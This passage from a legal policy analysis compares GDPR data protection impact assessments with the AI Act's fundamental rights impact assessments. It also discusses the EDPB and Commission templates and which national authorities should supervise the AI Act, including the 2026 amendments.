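The same report describes DPIAs as "more horizontal" and FRIAs as concerning specific cases. This is a little surprising, because the EDPB and the EDPS argued in 2021 that it was the DPIA that examined a specific use in its context. The contrast is probably about the scope of the two duties, since the DPIA duty applies much more widely.

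The EDPB and the Commission have each drafted an official form. The EDPB adopted its *Template for Data Protection Impact Assessment* (2026) on 10 March 2026 for public consultation, which ran until 9 June. Neither the template nor the EDPB's companion guide, *Template for Data Protection Impact Assessment Explainer* (2026), mentions AI, the AI Act or the FRIA. The EDPB says that once the template is final, every data protection authority will begin to adopt it, either as its only template or as a "meta-template" with which national templates must be compatible.

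The template's failure to mention AI is a missed opportunity, but it does not prevent a shared document. Controllers may assess risk with any method, and the template is one way to record the minimum results. They must state what the DPIA covers and leaves out, and could naturally mention a FRIA there. They may also link to other documents. The Catalan form could probably be made compatible with few changes.

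The European Commission's FRIA template will leave deployers less freedom, because once it is final they will have to use it to prepare the FRIA and notify the results. The Commission published a draft on 16 November 2026 and is taking comments until 15 January 2027. The AI Office wrote the draft with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, following the order of the six items in Article 27, and invited deployers to try it on one of their own systems. The Commission will turn the final template into an online tool.

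A bank can therefore keep one working file, but it will have to transfer its answers from the Catalan form to the Commission's before sending them to the authorities. Being able to cite or copy the DPIA should make this easier. A draft explanatory notice accompanies the Commission's template. The Commission's examples of what the notice covers include how the FRIA relates to the provider's duties, but not how it relates to the DPIA. Most deployers filling in the form will also be working from a DPIA, so the final notice ought to explain which passages they can reuse.

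Deployers might still find the Catalan ratings useful for working out their answers. The Commission's questions follow Article 27, which requires a deployer to identify the risks of harm but does not specify how to rate them. If the final template does not prescribe a method, a deployer could do its analysis with the Catalan software and copy the conclusions into the official form.

Public bodies in the Netherlands face the same problem. They have a model DPIA for central government and the IAMA, a human rights assessment for algorithms, including simple rule-based systems that are not AI. According to *AI in the public sector*, by the legal consultancy ICTRecht, the IAMA has matched the AI Act's requirements since an update in February 2026, and the interior ministry has published guidance on using it with the model DPIA. The ministry's solution is close to the Catalan one, though the ministry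 is not a data protection authority. ICTRecht also says that the law prescribes no form for the DPIA or the FRIA. For the FRIA, that will be true only until the Commission's template is final.

### How much of the FRIA a DPIA could absorb

For the loan software, a thorough DPIA could cover most of the FRIA. The EDPB's template helps here, although it doesn't mention AI. It separates risks that arise when something goes wrong, such as a data breach, from risks that exist "even if everything works exactly as designed", as the EDPB's guide puts it. A scoring system that works as intended but turns away too many migrants poses the second kind of risk. Controllers must assess such risks alongside necessity and proportionality, so a DPIA that follows the template covers much more than security.

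The EDPB and EDPS expected few AI systems under the Act to use no personal data. If they were right, such systems are probably a small problem. The harder cases are those where a decision harms people the system holds no data on, such as the children of a refused applicant.

Effects on groups fit poorly into the EDPB's template. It requires the controller to consider the benefits of the processing for the individual "and collectively", but to weigh them only against the impact on the people whose data the controller uses. The bank may count cheaper credit for all its customers as a benefit. But if its software cuts lending in one district and house prices fall there, the template has no clear place for the loss to neighbours who never applied for a loan. A large number of affected people can raise a risk rating, but this still counts individuals, not the effect on the neighbourhood. The Catalan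 form refers to third parties, which gives the bank a better reason to mention the neighbours.

Some rights also have little to do with how a controller handles data. Mantelero gives the example of companion robots in education, which may convey values to children and so affect their freedom of thought and the cultural diversity around them. A DPIA would cover the robot's recordings and what the school does with them. But the robot would convey the same values if it recorded nothing, so a DPIA would cover that influence only under a stretched reading of the GDPR.

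Other differences come from the form more than the law. The EDPB's template has an empty column for effects on rights and freedoms, with no list of rights to choose from. Controllers must cover at least the threats of unauthorised access to data, unwanted changes to data and data loss. A hurried controller can fill the column with data breaches and leave out discrimination, which a careful one would include. The Catalan method makes affected rights harder to overlook because users must identify them before rating anything.

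The AI Act has one list of high-risk uses for the whole EU, while each national data protection authority publishes its own list of processing that requires a DPIA. The EDPB's template has a field for the national list. A bank that lends in three countries can check one annex to see whether it needs a FRIA, but may have to check three national lists for the DPIA. The answer will hardly vary between countries for credit scoring, though it could for less obvious uses.

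The separate approach carries a particular risk in recruitment. The AEPD's *La Agencia recuerda las garantías para utilizar IA* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the Spanish data protection authority warned a company about an AI tool it might introduce to screen and evaluate CVs. A private employer needs only a DPIA for such a tool, so it must consider discrimination against applicants in the DPIA. If authorities teach organisations that fundamental rights belong in the FRIA part of the file, employers may fill in the DPIA part, find that they can skip the last five pages, and never assess discrimination.

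## Who should supervise the AI Act

An organisation that keeps its DPIA and FRIA in one file may still have to deal with two authorities. It must consult the data protection authority if the DPIA shows a high remaining risk, and it sends the FRIA results to the market surveillance authority. Each country decides, within limits, whether these are the same body.

A data protection authority can order a controller to change or stop its use of personal data. A market surveillance authority can also act against the provider and ultimately have a system withdrawn from the market. Suppose a council's software ranks recent migrants too low for housing benefit. The data protection authority could stop that council from using it, while the market surveillance authority could make the supplier fix it for every council that bought it. A single authority with both roles could review the file once and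 choose the appropriate remedy. With two authorities, the council may satisfy one and then learn that the other finds the same safeguard inadequate.

### The authorities' case in 2021

In their 2021 joint opinion, the EDPB and EDPS asked legislators to make data protection authorities the national supervisors under the AI Act. Their arguments deserve close scrutiny because the two bodies were seeking a larger role for their own members.

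The data protection authorities pointed out that they already enforced the GDPR against AI systems that use personal data, so they had some understanding of AI, computing and fundamental rights, and knew how to assess the risks of new technologies. The opinion qualified this with "to some extent", which seems fair, because judging whether a bank may use a customer's payment history takes different skills from testing whether a model is accurate.

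The second argument was that two separate authorities would often examine the same system, because most systems under the Act would use personal data, and might contradict each other. A single authority would interpret the rules consistently and give companies one contact point. This works better for a company that sells software for scoring people than for the maker of an AI-based medical device, which already answers to a medical device regulator and would gain another contact point.

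The argument from independence had the strongest legal basis. The Commission's draft did not require the national supervisors to be independent, and it made them report to the Commission on some of their work. Data protection authorities would have had the same reporting duty when they supervised police systems, which the two bodies thought incompatible with the authorities' independence. The draft's limits on live facial recognition by police also rested on the EU treaty article on data protection, which requires independent control. That is a strong reason to have an independent supervisor for those limits, but it doesn't extend to the rest of the Act. A government could also, in principle, make another regulator equally independent.

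The EDPB and EDPS also wanted a single contact point for each AI system across the EU. They suggested that the European AI Board, where national authorities coordinate, could name one country's authority to enforce the Act for an organisation active in more than half of the member states. This resembles Ireland's leading role under the GDPR.

### What the Act gave them

Article 70 of the Act lets member states choose the general supervisors instead of giving that role to data protection authorities. It requires the chosen bodies to act independently and impartially, a looser standard than the GDPR's "complete independence".

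Article 74(8) requires each member state to appoint either its data protection authority or another body that meets the same conditions of independence to supervise certain systems. These are high-risk AI systems in law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control, the administration of justice and democratic processes, and biometric systems used in those areas. Article 74(9) makes the EDPS the market surveillance authority for EU institutions, except the Court of Justice when it acts as a court. Under Article 74(6), financial supervisors oversee the AI systems of banks and other regulated financial institutions, although a member state may choose another authority if it ensures coordination.

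| Deployer | DPIA, if a high risk remains | FRIA results |
|---|---|---|
| Police force | Data protection authority | Data protection authority or an equally independent body |
| Bank that scores loan applicants | Data protection authority | Financial supervisor, unless the country has chosen another body |
| Council that ranks benefit applications | Data protection authority | Whichever body the country has chosen |
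| EU institution | EDPS | EDPS |

Only the EU institutions are certain to have the same authority read both assessments. But the new rule on reusing a DPIA in a FRIA does not mention the DPIAs these institutions write under a separate regulation. Nothing seems to prevent them from using one document for both.

The financial supervisor is the default authority for credit scoring and for life and health insurance, the only uses for which most private companies must carry out a FRIA. The dispute over who should read FRIAs is therefore mostly about those carried out by public bodies such as councils, schools and benefit agencies.

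### The EDPB's narrower claim of 2024

The EDPB returned to the subject in Statement 3/2024, adopted on 16 July 2024, according to McCann FitzGerald's *EDPB Statement on the Role of Data Protection Authorities*. The Act had appeared in the Official Journal four days earlier, and governments were about to choose the authorities that would supervise it.

The EDPB said data protection authorities should supervise the systems in Article 74(8), where the Act already made them one of two options. For the other uses in Annex III, it asked member states only to consider appointing them, particularly in sectors where processing personal data is likely to affect people's rights. This request did not cover sectors, such as finance, for which the Act names a supervisor. The EDPB also wanted data protection authorities that became market surveillance authorities to be their country's single contact point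 under the Act.

The EDPB's main reason was the same as in 2021. Agence Europe's *EDPB encourages Member States to use their data protection authorities* quotes it as crediting these authorities with "experience and expertise in dealing with the impact of AI on fundamental rights". But the EDPB now proposed them as supervisors for a list of sensitive uses rather than the whole Act, leaving out AI in products such as lifts and toys. This position is more convincing, because the uses in Annex III mostly involve decisions about people. Even if every government had followed the recommendation, however, two authorities would still have read the assessments of the bank in the table.

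The statement prompted a letter from the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises part of the Act. The EDPB replied in November 2024, stressing that it needed to work with the AI Office and the AI Board, especially on high-risk systems, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued EDPB response on the role of data protection authorities*.

### Different choices in different countries

Early national plans varied considerably. In November 2024 the Dutch data protection authority and the country's digital infrastructure inspectorate jointly advised their government to have the data protection authority supervise most of the uses listed in Annex III and to leave AI in products to the existing product inspectorates. In September 2025 the Irish government named fifteen authorities, including the Data Protection Commission and the Central Bank. That same month the French government proposed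 dividing the work among many bodies, including CNIL, with the consumer protection directorate as coordinator.

Germany departed furthest from what the EDPB had asked for. The digital ministry's 2025 draft law gave the main role to the Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecommunications and energy, and assigned supervision of the systems in Article 74(8) to an independent chamber inside that agency. The draft relied on the Act's second option for these systems, a body that meets the same conditions as a data protection authority. The German data protection authorities objected to the draft.

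Many governments were slow to choose supervisors for the AI Act, which helped delay the high-risk rules. Every member state already had a data protection authority, so giving it the work might have saved some time if governments had also provided enough staff.

### The case for other regulators

The AI Act is largely a product safety law. Providers must test a system, document it, follow technical standards and affix the CE mark, and authorities check products on the market. An agency like Germany's, which checks whether radio equipment meets EU requirements, already does similar work. Data protection authorities mostly investigate organisations rather than products.

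The EDPB and EDPS came close to conceding the point in 2021. EU law on market surveillance provides for physical and laboratory checks on product samples, and they could not see how these checks fitted the EDPS's existing role. They asked legislators to clarify what the EDPS would have to do. Much of the difficulty concerns physical products, though. A recruitment tool has no physical sample to test. To find out whether it disadvantages women, an authority needs data, statisticians and an understanding of discrimination law.

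Funding is a harder problem. The joint opinion warned that the EDPS would need "significantly higher financial and human resources" than the Commission had planned, and that unclear new tasks could endanger its work on data protection. A national authority that received the AI Act without a larger budget would also have to choose between its old duties and its new ones. Any other regulator would need more money too, so this is mainly an argument for funding whichever authority gets the job. But a data protection authority must also handle complaints from individuals, who would probably wait longer for a response if its budget didn't grow.

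Some critics of a single supervisor worry that it would treat every AI question as a data protection question. The worry has some basis, because the Act also covers systems that use no personal data, and the Irish authority's AI work mostly improved how companies handle data. An authority used to asking whether a company may hold certain data could easily ask that first about benefit software and check the software's error rate last. A product regulator has the opposite habit, and may approve an accurate system without asking whether the council should use it to rank people.

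Two authorities reviewing the assessments could therefore catch more problems than one. A data protection authority that has already accepted a council's DPIA may also be reluctant to find fault with a FRIA based on the same facts. On balance, the case for having data protection authorities supervise AI is good for public-sector decisions about people and weak for AI inside machines and devices. The Dutch advice recommended roughly this division.

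### The opinion on the Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the amendments that became the 2026 regulation. The *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), adopted on 20 January, no longer asked governments to appoint data protection authorities as supervisors. In a press release by the EDPB and EDPS (2026), the EDPB's chair, Anu Talus, claimed "a central role" for these authorities in matters of personal data. The emphasis changed partly because the proposal did not reopen the question of national supervisors.

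The opinion mentions the planned joint guidelines on the GDPR and the AI Act, but does not discuss DPIAs, Article 27, or whether a deployer should be able to reuse a DPIA in a FRIA.

Its request on registration nevertheless affects who writes a FRIA. A provider may conclude that its system is not high-risk even though Annex III lists the use, for instance because the system performs only a narrow preparatory task. The provider must then register the system in a public EU database. The Commission wanted to abolish this duty and estimated that doing so would save at most 1,485 companies €100 each, or €148,500 a year. The EDPB and EDPS called the savings negligible and warned that providers would claim the exemption too readily. If a provider claims it wrongly, its customers may all skip the FRIA, but they or the authorities may notice the mistake in the register.

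The EDPB and EDPS also commented on regulatory sandboxes, in which companies develop and test AI under an authority's supervision. The Act already involved data protection authorities in national sandboxes, but the Commission's proposal for an EU-level sandbox run by the AI Office had no such rule. The gap mattered because an authority that has helped to supervise a project and given guidance on the GDPR cannot later fine the participant under the GDPR. The two bodies therefore wanted the Act to specify which national authority would be competent. They also asked for the EDPB to have an advisory role in EU-level sandboxes and an observer's seat on the AI Board, where the EDPS already had one.

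| Request in January 2026 | Result in the 2026 regulation |
|---|---|
| Keep the registration duty | Kept, with less information |
| Involve data protection authorities in EU-level sandboxes | Met |
| Settle in the Act which of them is competent | Left to later Commission rules |
| Give the EDPB an advisory role in EU-level sandboxes | Not met |
| Give the EDPB an observer's seat on the AI Board | Not met |
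| State in an article that the AI Office does not supervise EU institutions' systems | Stated only in a recital, the Act's explanatory text |
| Protect data protection authorities' independence and existing powers | Met |
| Limit market surveillance authorities to passing on requests for documents | Not expressly met |

The result on registration is worse than the table suggests. The European Parliament and Council removed from the register the provider's short summary of why it considers its system not high-risk. The EDPB and EDPS had defended the register partly because the public could see those reasons there. A local council can still see which exemption the provider relies on, but it will have to ask the provider for the reasons.

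The regulation also adds a third authority in some cases. The AI Office alone now supervises the providers of many AI systems built on a general-purpose model that the provider, or another company in its group, developed. It supervises deployers of these systems only if they belong to the same group. If a council buys benefits software of this kind, the AI Office supervises the supplier, but the council still sends its FRIA to the national authority and, if necessary, its DPIA to the data protection authority. A national authority that suspects the supplier of breaking the rules can ask the AI Office to act, and the AI Office must answer within four months.

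The last two rows of the table concern Article 77, which lets bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies and data protection authorities, obtain documents created under the Act. These bodies could previously ask the provider or deployer directly, but must now go through the market surveillance authority, which has to respond without undue delay. The EDPB and EDPS welcomed a central contact point but did not want it to judge whether a request was necessary. The new text gives access only where it is necessary for the requesting body's work, but does not specify who decides this.

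This may matter little to a data protection authority, because the authority keeps its GDPR power to demand information from the controller. If the council has put both assessments in one file, the authority can ask for the DPIA and will probably receive the FRIA with it. An equality body without such a power depends on the market surveillance authority.

Article 77 now also requires the authorities to assist each other and exchange information where necessary. A market surveillance authority could therefore ask the data protection authority for a DPIA that a FRIA cites. Often the data protection authority will not have the DPIA either, and asking the council will be quickest.
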